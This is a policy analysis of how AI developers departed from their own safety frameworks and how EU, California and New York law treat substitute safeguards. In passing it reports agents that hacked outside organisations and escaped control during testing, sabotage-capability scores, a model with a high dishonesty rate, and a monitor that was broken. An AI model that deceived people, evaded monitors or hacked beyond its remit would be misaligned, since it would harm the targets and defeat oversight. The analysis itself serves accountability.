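Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, who helped design the company's original policy, later described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", which suggests why subjective assessments are a problem. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher's article for the watchdog group the Midas Project, reports that Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under this pressure. But the pressure is strongest when the evidence is unclear, because finding that a model has crossed a threshold can be very expensive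 for the company.

The sabotage reports reduced the damage that a mistaken assessment could do, because Anthropic had already done much of the work that would have been required if Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold. This is a kind of substitution, and it arguably went beyond the policy, which required nothing for a model below the threshold. Anthropic could have been stricter by treating the threshold as crossed until it could show otherwise, as it had done with Opus 4 and biological weapons.

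Two weeks later, version 3 of the policy made such reporting routine through its Risk Reports, much as the building code eventually came to cover tall timber buildings.

### OpenAI's "ambiguous" requirement

OpenAI's 2025 framework requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment" of a model that reaches High capability in cybersecurity. This is because a misaligned model with these skills might attack the company that built it.

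One of the risks listed in the neighbouring column of the same table arises "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out, without human direction, a series of actions long enough for something like a major cyberattack. A model with both abilities might get around the sandboxes and monitors OpenAI uses to contain it.

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, so it was the first test of this requirement. When OpenAI released the model on 5 February 2026, it disclosed that it had been monitoring internal use of its models for five months. The monitors reviewed activity only after the fact, and OpenAI acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on the risks of internal use.

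OpenAI explained in the system card that it released the model anyway because it had "recently realized" that the wording of its framework was "ambiguous" and might give the impression that every High model needed these safeguards. It said it had meant to require them only for models that also had long-range autonomy, which it did not think GPT-5.3-Codex had.

The Midas Project accused OpenAI of failing to follow its framework. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode who had read the documents, wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). Calvin also objected that OpenAI had neither admitted a departure nor updated the framework before the release.

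#### Which reading fits the text?

OpenAI's reading has some support. The column heading calls the safeguards "risk-specific", which suggests that each one responds to a risk in the neighbouring column. The only risk in that column involving a misaligned model depends on long-range autonomy. Someone who interpreted the safeguard by its purpose could reasonably reach the same reading as OpenAI.

The requirement's wording does not support OpenAI's reading, because its only condition is the scale of internal use and it does not mention autonomy. A second table in the framework also weakens that reading. It lists a misalignment report, for any model with High capability in any category, as a potential response to long-range autonomy. That entry would add very little if the first table already applied only to autonomous models. On the Midas Project's reading, both tables have a purpose. The first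 covers every model with High cybersecurity capability, and the second adds autonomous models with High capability in biology or AI research.

OpenAI also could have relied on the model's limitations without reinterpreting the requirement. It could have tried to meet the requirement with the framework's claim of "lack of autonomous capability", by arguing that GPT-5.3-Codex was unable to carry out an attack alone. That would have been an ordinary safety argument, and the framework suggests supporting it with evaluations showing that the model can't act autonomously in the way OpenAI fears.

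OpenAI did not have that evidence. In the same system card, it admitted that it lacked "robust evaluations and thresholding for long-range autonomy" and had relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks.

If the requirement applied to every High model, OpenAI therefore had to show that this one lacked autonomy. If it applied only to autonomous models, OpenAI owed no safeguards until it found autonomy, which it had no robust way of doing. Mowshowitz argues that the safeguards were required even on OpenAI's reading, because the company had not ruled out autonomy. OpenAI had followed that principle for cybersecurity, where it treated the model as High because it could not rule out that the model was.

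#### Was the model autonomous?

An OpenAI spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not shown long-range autonomy on the substitute tests, and that experts inside the company, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. Independent evidence supports that view. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, reported in *Model Evaluation* that GPT-5.3-Codex did not complete any of its multi-stage attack scenarios. The model often found a plausible way in but did not keep its reasoning coherent from one stage to the next. These scenarios are closer to the framework's definition of autonomy than a long coding session is.

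Other results suggest the opposite. In OpenAI's simulated networks, the model succeeded in 80% of the scenarios, compared with about 53% for its predecessor, and OpenAI thought this suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". US government testers saw the model make new findings after tens of hours of analysis. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks of autonomous work.

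Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave the model an average score of 0.88 out of 1 for its ability to sabotage AI research when told to, up from 0.66 for the previous Codex model. Apollo found little deceptive behaviour but warned that the increase might reduce confidence in safety arguments based mainly on what a model cannot do. The tasks were short and did not test whether the model could hide its sabotage from real monitors.

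OpenAI may well have been right about the model, but the Midas Project has the better reading of the framework's text. OpenAI reinterpreted that text and, if the Midas Project is correct, also clearly breached it.

The framework had no good way to settle the matter. It gives the Safety Advisory Group the final decision when it is unclear whether a model is covered, but it has no equivalent rule for when the safeguards are unclear. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group and can overrule it. The company could have amended the text before the release through its normal procedure, which also involves the group and the leadership. Critics could then have argued about the amendment.

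OpenAI promised to make its intended meaning explicit in a future version of its framework. That version does not appear to be out yet, so the disputed wording remains. The company said it was confident that it had complied with California's law on safety frameworks, and the state's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation. Mowshowitz found it awkward that OpenAI was exposed to enforcement because it had made a good commitment and been honest about not meeting it.

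### Had OpenAI's models reached the Critical threshold?

The autonomy dispute returned in July 2026, when GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and a more capable, unreleased OpenAI model took part in the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI treated GPT-5.6 as High in cybersecurity. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already passed its own red lines* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several safety experts said the incident looked like evidence of the next level up, Critical.

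A model can meet OpenAI's definition of Critical in either of two ways:

- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended, critical systems without human help.
- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, thought the framework's plain wording covered the incident. But he saw room for dispute, because the flaws involved might not have been severe enough to satisfy "all severity levels". That doubt affects only the first test, which requires success against "many" systems, so a single incident could hardly satisfy it anyway. The second test fits better, because one attack could be enough. Whether this attack qualified depends on how new the strategy was and how well defended the target was, but the framework doesn't define either standard.

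OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the threshold but promised a technical report after a review with outside advisers. On 7 August, it said it had assessed its previous models, "including GPT-5.6-Sol", as High. The announcement did not name the unreleased model from the break-in or explain why the incident had not changed the assessment. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network had argued in July that if the incident did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to say much more about how the threshold worked. OpenAI never explained its reading, so his criticism still stands, and the case is hard to classify as anything more definite than a disputed interpretation.

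Johnston also returned to the argument about GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had argued in February that misalignment safeguards were required once a High model had long-range autonomy. The models in the break-in had reportedly operated on their own for days, so by OpenAI's reading the safeguards now seemed to be required. In August, OpenAI disclosed that its monitoring had not covered all of its models' tool use in training and internal work. Whether this broke the framework depends partly on whether an evaluation counts as "large-scale internal deployment", which is also undefined.

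### A partial halt and a promised rewrite

OpenAI's August announcements responded to the break-in and to Astra, a model that was not involved in it. OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, at which the company's framework requires it to "halt further development".

OpenAI was more selective. Besides pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks and delaying its largest run, it stopped only the work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. Some training and testing met the requirements and could continue. On 18 August, OpenAI reported that a significant number of other tasks were still paused.

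News reports described OpenAI's obligation differently. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the company to slow development until it had the right safeguards, which is weaker than the framework's wording, "halt". Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described a commitment to pause development and reported that OpenAI had never before paused any of its AI development over safety concerns.

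On one reading, OpenAI complied with its framework. The text requires a halt only until the company has "specified" safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. On 7 August OpenAI listed stricter controls, including isolated test environments, restricted network access and monitoring of everything Astra did as an agent. If those controls met a Critical standard, work that used them could go ahead at once. But the framework contains no Critical standard, and OpenAI did not publish one at the time. On a stricter reading, all development of Astra should have stopped until it published one. Outsiders could not tell how much of the work continued.

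Still, the framework clearly influenced what OpenAI did. The company reported "great cost and delays" to its research, whereas no one could show that the misalignment requirement had as much effect in February. The pause is best described as partial compliance based on a favourable reading.

OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company presented them as part of a broader tightening of standards as its models became more capable. That can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI's announcement named the break-in as one of two reasons for the changes and described work it had paused immediately after the break-in.

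In the same announcement, OpenAI promised to revise the Preparedness Framework. In the April 2025 version, it had predicted that it would update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical threshold, but it had published no update when it concluded that Astra had crossed that threshold. OpenAI did not break a promise, because it had only predicted the update, but it had to apply its strictest rules before it had finished writing them.

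### xAI's honesty limit

xAI's case is simpler because its rule was a number. xAI (2025) published a risk management framework on 20 August 2025. One of its conditions for releasing a model was a dishonesty rate below one in two on MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model under pressure will contradict what it otherwise treats as true.

About a week later, xAI released a coding model with a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) describes the model as fast and able to edit files and run code through other programs. xAI said it was not concerned because the model was less capable than Grok 4 in areas that could be misused, and because it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant.

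The forum post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objected that xAI had not directly acknowledged breaking its rule. Gallagher argues that the risk of losing control of a model is, if anything, greater when it works as an agent. For instance, a coding agent that falsely reports running a test could do more damage than a chatbot that gives a false answer, because people may build on the agent's work without checking it.

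xAI's reasons might have justified an exemption. MASK may be a poor measure of how a coding model behaves at work, and a rule that fits one kind of model badly is a normal reason to seek relief. But the rule had no exception for coding models, and xAI had published it only days earlier, when it presumably knew that this model was coming. It was a plain breach, as Drew, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, also reported on the basis of company documents.

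xAI faced no known penalty. It later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which had a dishonesty rate of 49%, just under the limit. At the end of the year, xAI (2025) published a new framework to comply with California's law.

### Google's Deep Think update

The case against Google is weaker. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, it updated Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini 3 spends longer on a problem. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

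When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a Google spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later said that Google had done additional evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on the newer model, and that for seven days the public was using a model whose evaluations Google had not published.

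Part of the jump came from giving the model more time to think, so the earlier version of Deep Think, which scored about 45%, is a fairer comparison than Gemini 3 Pro. An increase from 45% to 84.6% still looks "material", and if so, Google's promise to carry out evaluations applied regardless of the underlying model. Google's first answer reinterpreted the promise to exclude a large improvement when the underlying model was the same. Its second answer was that it had carried out the evaluations, and if that is accurate, it complied. Google did not publish the additional evaluations when it launched the update, so outsiders could not check.

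### How many used an exceptions procedure?

None of these departures went through a defined procedure for exceptions.

| Case | Type | How the company handled it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testing, 2024 | Two plain breaches, a substitution and an exemption | Disclosed it afterwards, with a new policy |
| Anthropic's insider footnote, 2025 | Rewriting | Amended the policy before the release |
| xAI's honesty limit, 2025 | Plain breach | Gave reasons in the model card |
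| Anthropic's sabotage reports, 2025–26 | Substitution, if it was a departure at all | Made a separate promise, then rewrote the policy |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, 2026 | Reinterpretation, and probably a breach | Added a note to the system card |
| Google's Deep Think, 2026 | Disputed | Answered questions from a watchdog |
| OpenAI's Critical threshold, 2026 | Disputed interpretation, then partial compliance | Made public announcements and promised a rewrite |

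In most cases the company had no suitable procedure. The only clause in OpenAI's framework for lowering a required safeguard covers cases where rivals have weaker safeguards, and neither of OpenAI's disputes was about that. The framework's fast track for urgent risks speeds up decisions but does not waive requirements. Employees can report suspected violations, and OpenAI promises to investigate them, but that happens after the fact.

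In 2025, Anthropic's policy, unlike the others, allowed interim measures of equal strength. Anthropic amended the policy instead of using that provision. Amending was easier because nobody had to conclude that the new standard was as safe as the old one.

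## What does the law say about AI developers who comply by other means?

The European Union lets AI developers choose how to meet their legal duties, but expects them to justify an unusual choice to a regulator. California requires the largest developers to write a safety framework and follow it, so a developer that departs from what its framework says may now be breaking the law. New York has passed a similar law. The US federal government still relies mostly on voluntary promises.

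### "Alternative adequate means" in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, to document their models and have a policy for complying with copyright law (Article 53). Providers of the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk", must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure (Article 55). The Act does not prescribe particular filters or monitors.

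A provider has three ways to show that it has met these duties. If it complies with an official European standard, the law presumes that it has met the duties the standard covers. Until such standards exist, it can follow a code of practice that the authorities have judged adequate. Under Article 55(2), as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, a provider that does neither must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission", the EU's executive. Article 53(4) sets the same rule for the more general duties.

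This is an alternative means of compliance, not an exemption, because the duties stay the same. Unlike an airline, an AI developer does not need approval before using its own method to comply. The Commission may assess the alternative only after the model is on sale, and the Act does not require the Commission to publish a decision.

The European Commission has explained how to present an alternative, but not what standard it must meet. Its July 2025 guidelines suggest a "gap analysis" comparing the provider's measures with those in the code (European Commission, 2025). The provider must also report its measures to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. Such a provider can expect more requests for information and for access to its models, because the Office will know less about how it complies.

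A provider must comply with the Act but can do so without following the voluntary code. It is still expected to explain any difference between its measures and the code's in a gap analysis, which makes the code more important than a voluntary document would normally be. European aviation authorities probably do much the same when a rule is vague.

Signing the code has other advantages. The European Commission focuses on whether signatories follow it, and may reduce a fine for a company that has kept its commitments. But following the code is not conclusive proof of compliance with the Act. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a signatory can withdraw at any time, but would then have to show compliance by other means.

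Meta is the best-known developer in that position. It publicly refused to sign the code, as TechBriefly reports, and is missing from the list of signatories in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. Meta therefore has to justify its own measures on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the subjects of the code's three chapters. The Commission keeps the information it gathers confidential, so outsiders can't judge Meta's alternative unless Meta publishes it.

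xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It needs alternative means for transparency and copyright, but not for its safeguards against catastrophic risk.

### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand information, test models, require safeguards and order a provider to withdraw a model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the Commission describes informal technical discussions as the preferred first step.

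Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Mätzler infers that the Office expects companies either to have signed the code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". The wording suggests that the code is already the practical benchmark for companies that rejected it.

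Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. It asked more than 30 companies about copyright. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send a second one, then fine the company if it still does not answer.

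The break-in at Hugging Face increased the pressure. On 11 September, a spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). In October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

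Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover these incidents, because it generally excludes research and testing done before a model is put on the market. That argument is stronger for the unreleased OpenAI model involved in the break-in than for GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company had already released. If the lawyers are right, a developer would not need to show adequate means of compliance, alternative or otherwise, for some of its most dangerous tests.

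*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had asked both companies for more information, including how they had changed their safety practices. As far as is publicly known, the Commission has not fined anyone under these rules or ruled on whether a developer's alternative is adequate. Until it makes such a ruling, a company like Meta can't look to earlier decisions, as Boeing could when it wanted approval for its escape slides.

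### What may a signatory replace?

A developer that signs the code can still depart from some of its measures. The safety and security chapter requires each signatory to write its own framework and allows signatories flexibility in several ways.

| What the signatory may do | Condition | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a listed security measure | The substitute achieves the same objective | Alternative means of compliance |
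| Skip outside evaluation of a "similarly safe or safer" model | The model adds no material risk compared with a suitable reference model | Carveout based on equivalence |
| Go without outside evaluators because it can't find any | It searched early and allows for the extra uncertainty | Exemption |
| Skip the chapter's security commitment for a model | A more capable model is available for anyone to download | Exemption based on marginal risk |

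The broadest statement is in recital (f), in the introduction to the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Under this recital, a developer's method should count as an advance and merit consideration for wider use if the developer can show "equal or superior safety or security outcomes" by more efficient means. But the recital only helps people interpret the commitments that follow. It doesn't create a procedure for approving a substitute or specify who decides whether the outcomes are equal.

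Measure 6.2 has more practical effect. It lets a developer replace most of the listed security measures with alternatives that achieve the same objectives, for example because its computer systems are organised differently. The code lists email filtering as a way to stop attackers from tricking staff, but a developer might instead block all outside email to computers with access to its model weights. The rule is similar to the customized approach for payment cards, except that the developer doesn't need an outside assessor to test each substitute before using it.

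The rule on "similarly safe or safer" models saves developers from repeating work. Suppose a developer makes a smaller version of a model that has already been through the code's full risk assessment. The developer can skip the outside evaluation if the new version scores no higher on relevant tests of dangerous abilities and the developer knows of no other difference that would materially increase the risk. It must make this comparison separately for each systemic risk, so a model that is weaker at biology but better at hacking would still need outside evaluation for cybersecurity.

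This route has some of the same dangers as the "substantially equivalent" route for medical devices, which became the normal way to bring a device to market. The code limits this route by requiring the developer to know enough about the reference model and to have no good reason to think that model's risks are unacceptable. A developer knows its own models best, so it will find those easiest to use as references.

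The exception for developers that can't find a qualified evaluator is different, because nothing replaces the missing evaluation. The developer must look for one early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The exception has a practical basis, since the Commission acknowledged in 2025 that outside evaluation was still developing and that evaluators' methods might be inconsistent. But a developer could benefit from a shortage of evaluators, particularly if it offered them too little money or access.

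The code requires signatories to assess, at least once a year after releasing a model, whether their framework is adequate and whether they are following it. They must do this sooner if they have reason to doubt either. The assessment must include any "non-adherence" since the last one, the reasons for it, and plans to correct any continuing risk of it. When signatories change the framework, they must record how and why. They must send the AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework and each update within five business days of confirming it.

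That would have helped with Anthropic's missing test techniques in 2024, because the company knew they were missing. It would help less when a developer disputes what its framework requires. OpenAI maintained that it had never meant its framework to require misalignment safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, so by its own account it had no departure to record. The duty to send the Office a copy also doesn't mention the assessment, so the Office may have to ask for it.

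### How California enforces a company's own framework

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

Each of these developers must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework for catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights, outside assessments and the risks of using its models internally. The law doesn't specify how dangerous a model may be or how well a safeguard must work.

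A company that fails to follow its framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty. The same maximum applies to failing to publish a required document or report a serious incident, and to making materially false or misleading statements about the framework. A statement made in good faith that was reasonable in the circumstances does not count as a violation, but this defence does not cover a failure to follow the framework.

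The company can change its framework at any time without permission. It must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but the justification does not have to show that the new version is as safe as the old one.

Suppose a company's framework requires two employees to approve every download of model weights. The company wants to replace the second approval with an automated system that blocks suspicious downloads.

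- If it amends the framework first, it can make the switch legally even if the automated system is worse.
- If it makes the switch first, it has broken its framework even if the automated system is better.
- If its framework already allows "equally protective" measures, it can make the switch without an amendment, but the attorney general could argue in court that the new system is not equally protective.

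SB 53 is therefore better at controlling the order of a company's actions than the quality of a substitute measure. That is still useful, because amendments are public and critics can compare the old and new texts. The law was not yet in force when Anthropic narrowed its protection against insiders eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4. Today Anthropic would have to publish a justification for a material change like that, but it could still make it.

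The company can also write exceptions into its framework, and using them would count as following the framework. Examples include marginal-risk clauses and Anthropic's clause allowing deviations from its Risk Reports if it reports the deviations. A prosecutor would have to show that the company had misused the exception, which is harder than showing that a safeguard was missing.

### When a federal rule can replace California's

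SB 53 has one clause on equivalence, which covers only the reporting of serious incidents. Developers must normally report these to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute if the document is intended to deal with catastrophic risk and its reporting standards are at least "substantially equivalent" to California's. A developer that tells the office it will follow the federal standard complies with California's reporting rules as long as it meets that standard.

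If the company fails to meet the federal standard, it violates California law, even if the federal document is only guidance. The office must withdraw the designation if the federal standard no longer qualifies. A company that follows federal rules must still publish its framework and comply with it.

OpenAI had wanted something much broader. In August 2025, while the legislature was still considering the bill, it asked Governor Gavin Newsom to treat developers as meeting the state's requirements if they had signed the EU code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. That would have spared companies some duplicated work, but it would also have let them replace a duty that California could enforce with a code they could leave at any time or an agreement whose terms might be secret.

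### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that the company developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

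Xinhua describes claims under California's Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. Neither Xinhua nor Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, mentions a claim under SB 53. The complaint could still rely on SB 53 indirectly, because the Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful" business practices and prosecutors often use it to enforce other statutes.

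There are plausible reasons to prefer the older laws. To show that OpenAI broke its framework, the state would have to establish what phrases such as "large-scale internal deployment" mean. SB 53's definition of a reportable incident would also be hard to apply. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can count without an injury, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

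The Unfair Competition Law lets the state focus on whether OpenAI's practices were unfair and its public statements misleading. Bonta is seeking court orders to change the company's conduct, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. That amount is much smaller than SB 53's $1 million, but the total can be large if there are many violations. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, based on a count of its deceptive marketing messages.

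OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesperson told Boone that the company had published technical and independent reports on the break-in and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the allegations yet. If the state wins, companies could be liable for misleading safety promises even when they are too general to enforce under SB 53.

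### New York and the federal proposals

New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing to changes that brought it close to California's law. Large developers will have to publish a framework, comply with it, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The state will be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers.

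The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 included a stricter rule, which the final law dropped. It would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Violations would have been difficult to prove, because the parties would have argued about what risk was reasonable, but a developer could not have escaped the prohibition by rewriting its own framework.

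| Law | What the developer must meet | Is another method allowed? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Legal duties to assess and reduce risk | Yes, if it is "adequate" | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Its own published framework | If the framework allows it, or after an amendment | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Its own published framework | If the framework allows it, or after an amendment | $1 million, then $3 million |

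The Trump administration has preferred voluntary commitments. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that in September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point plan that includes independent audits and "robust internal controls". Signing the plan does not excuse a company from state law.

Another federal proposal, the SANDBOX Act, would let AI companies ask the White House science office to waive or modify federal regulations for two years at a time, up to ten years in total. Senator Ted Cruz introduced it in September 2025. An applicant would have to describe the risks and how it would reduce them, but would not have to show that the public would be as safe as under the waived rule. The bill is aimed at existing federal rules in fields such as health care and transport, so it would not directly excuse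 a company from California's SB 53.

Congress could override California's requirements by passing a federal law that pre-empts them, even if the federal rules were weaker. SB 53's own clause accepts a federal substitute only if it is substantially equivalent. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and called for federal legislation to displace them, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself.

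Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner have proposed a stricter federal regime. According to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026), their bill of 24 September 2026 would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. A four-day violation could cost as much as the maximum penalty under SB 53.

### Does enforcing self-written rules encourage vague ones?

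In principle, a lawyer who wants to reduce a company's exposure under SB 53 will prefer vague promises, because a breach of a vague promise is harder to prove. This is true even if the company intends to meet a more specific standard. However, people outside the company learn much less from vague wording.

It is hard to show that the California law has made frameworks vaguer, because developers evidently had reasons other than the threat of a fine to write them that way. Anthropic replaced much of its old framework with more general language in February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect, but it had begun making its requirements less prescriptive in 2024 and gave other reasons for both changes. OpenAI's promise to "sufficiently minimize" risk dates from April 2025, before the legislature passed the bill.

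The small size of California's fine also weakens the theory. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue could be fined $600 million under the AI Act, but only $1 million for a single violation in California. Avoiding a $1 million fine is a weak reason to rewrite a whole safety policy. Bad publicity and the cost of an investigation probably matter more, and a company can suffer both without being fined. After GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI promised to clarify the clause at issue to match its own, narrower reading. This is the best example so far of a company wanting to limit a specific promise after critics tried to hold it to the wording.

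The EU's approach gives companies more reason to be specific. The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (Samwald et al.) requires signatories to describe and justify the levels of risk they will accept and the safeguards they would need at each level. The AI Office can ask for more detail, and a company that refuses may have trouble showing that it complies with the AI Act. Because the duties are set by law, a company that deletes a promise from its framework still has the underlying duty.

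But the AI Office still depends heavily on what companies tell it. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that the Office is enforcing the Act using definitions that providers partly control, including what "safe" means and when a company has done enough testing. She proposes a public list of such choices. Each company would have to disclose how it made them, but would not have to make them in a particular way. An open letter from several civil society groups, summarised by Uuk, asks the EU to build its own capacity to verify companies' claims, such as test results.

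California could discourage vagueness by requiring a measurable level of performance for each important safeguard. On its own, that would encourage companies to choose levels they could easily meet. For example, xAI's limit on dishonesty was clear, but it would have allowed a model to lie in almost half of the test cases. To prevent this, the state would also have to set a minimum level, or have someone other than the company judge whether a company's chosen level was strict enough.

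## Who should decide whether a substitute safeguard is good enough?

Today the developer that wants to use a substitute usually decides. The decision could instead go to its board, an auditor it pays, an outside reviewer it doesn't pay, a government testing institute, a regulator or a court. Take the earlier example of a developer that wants to replace a filter that misses at most 1% of dangerous requests with a cheaper filter and a monitor that each miss 10%. A good adjudicator of that request would have:

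- enough expertise to ask whether the two layers miss the same requests
- access to the evidence, including results the developer would not show a competitor
- independence, so that it loses nothing by refusing
- the power to refuse in a way the developer can't ignore
- enough speed to decide before the developer has replaced the model
- a public record of its reasons
- a route of appeal, for the developer and for people who would bear the risk

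No candidate does well on all seven. The ratings below are rough judgements about typical arrangements.

| Candidate | Expertise | Evidence | Independence | Power to refuse | Speed | Public record | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company officers | High | Full | None | Yes | Days | Whatever the company publishes | Sometimes, to the board |
| Board or trust | Mixed | What managers show it | Partial | Yes | Weeks | Rare | None |
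| Paid auditor | High, if well chosen | Set by contract | Weak | Only if the contract gives it | Weeks | Set by contract | None |
| Unpaid reviewer | High | By agreement | Better, but incomplete | No | Weeks or months | Yes, with redactions | None |
| Government testing institute | High | By agreement | Strong | No | Days or weeks | Partial | None |
| Regulator | Depends on its budget | Can demand it | Strong on paper | Yes | Months | Usually | To a court |
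| Court | Low on technical questions | What the parties produce | Strongest | Yes, on legal grounds | Years | Yes | To a higher court |

Company officers know the most about a substitute safeguard and have the most to gain from its approval. A board can overrule them, and Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake in the company, but both depend heavily on what managers tell them. An auditor may want the client to hire it again, as payment-card assessors and the peer reviewers of unusual buildings do.

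A government institute such as UK AISI has no contract to lose by reporting that a safeguard failed. It broke the monitor on GPT-5.3-Codex in about ten hours. But it has no power to stop a release, and OpenAI judged that the jailbreaks were no reason to delay.

Courts usually review these decisions late, and they consider whether the decision-maker followed the law, not whether the safeguard works. In the Indian Point case, an appeals court sent the exemption back to the NRC more than five years after the agency granted it, and only because the agency had not explained why it left the public out.

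### How the companies decide now

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. OpenAI announced in 2024 that the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. This gives the committee real power to refuse a release, but the people who prepare the evidence still work for the people who want to release the model.

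At Anthropic, internal experts draft each Risk Report and collect criticism from colleagues. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may develop or release. The officer also proposes changes to the policy, decides how to interpret it, and receives reports of violations, which could include complaints about decisions the officer helped make.

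Anthropic has some internal checks on these decisions. At least 200 employees receive the final, unredacted report. Staff can report a suspected breach anonymously and can choose to take it to an executive who doesn't answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the complaint is about that officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. About once a year, the company also commissions an outside review of whether it followed its own procedures, but not of whether its decisions were good.

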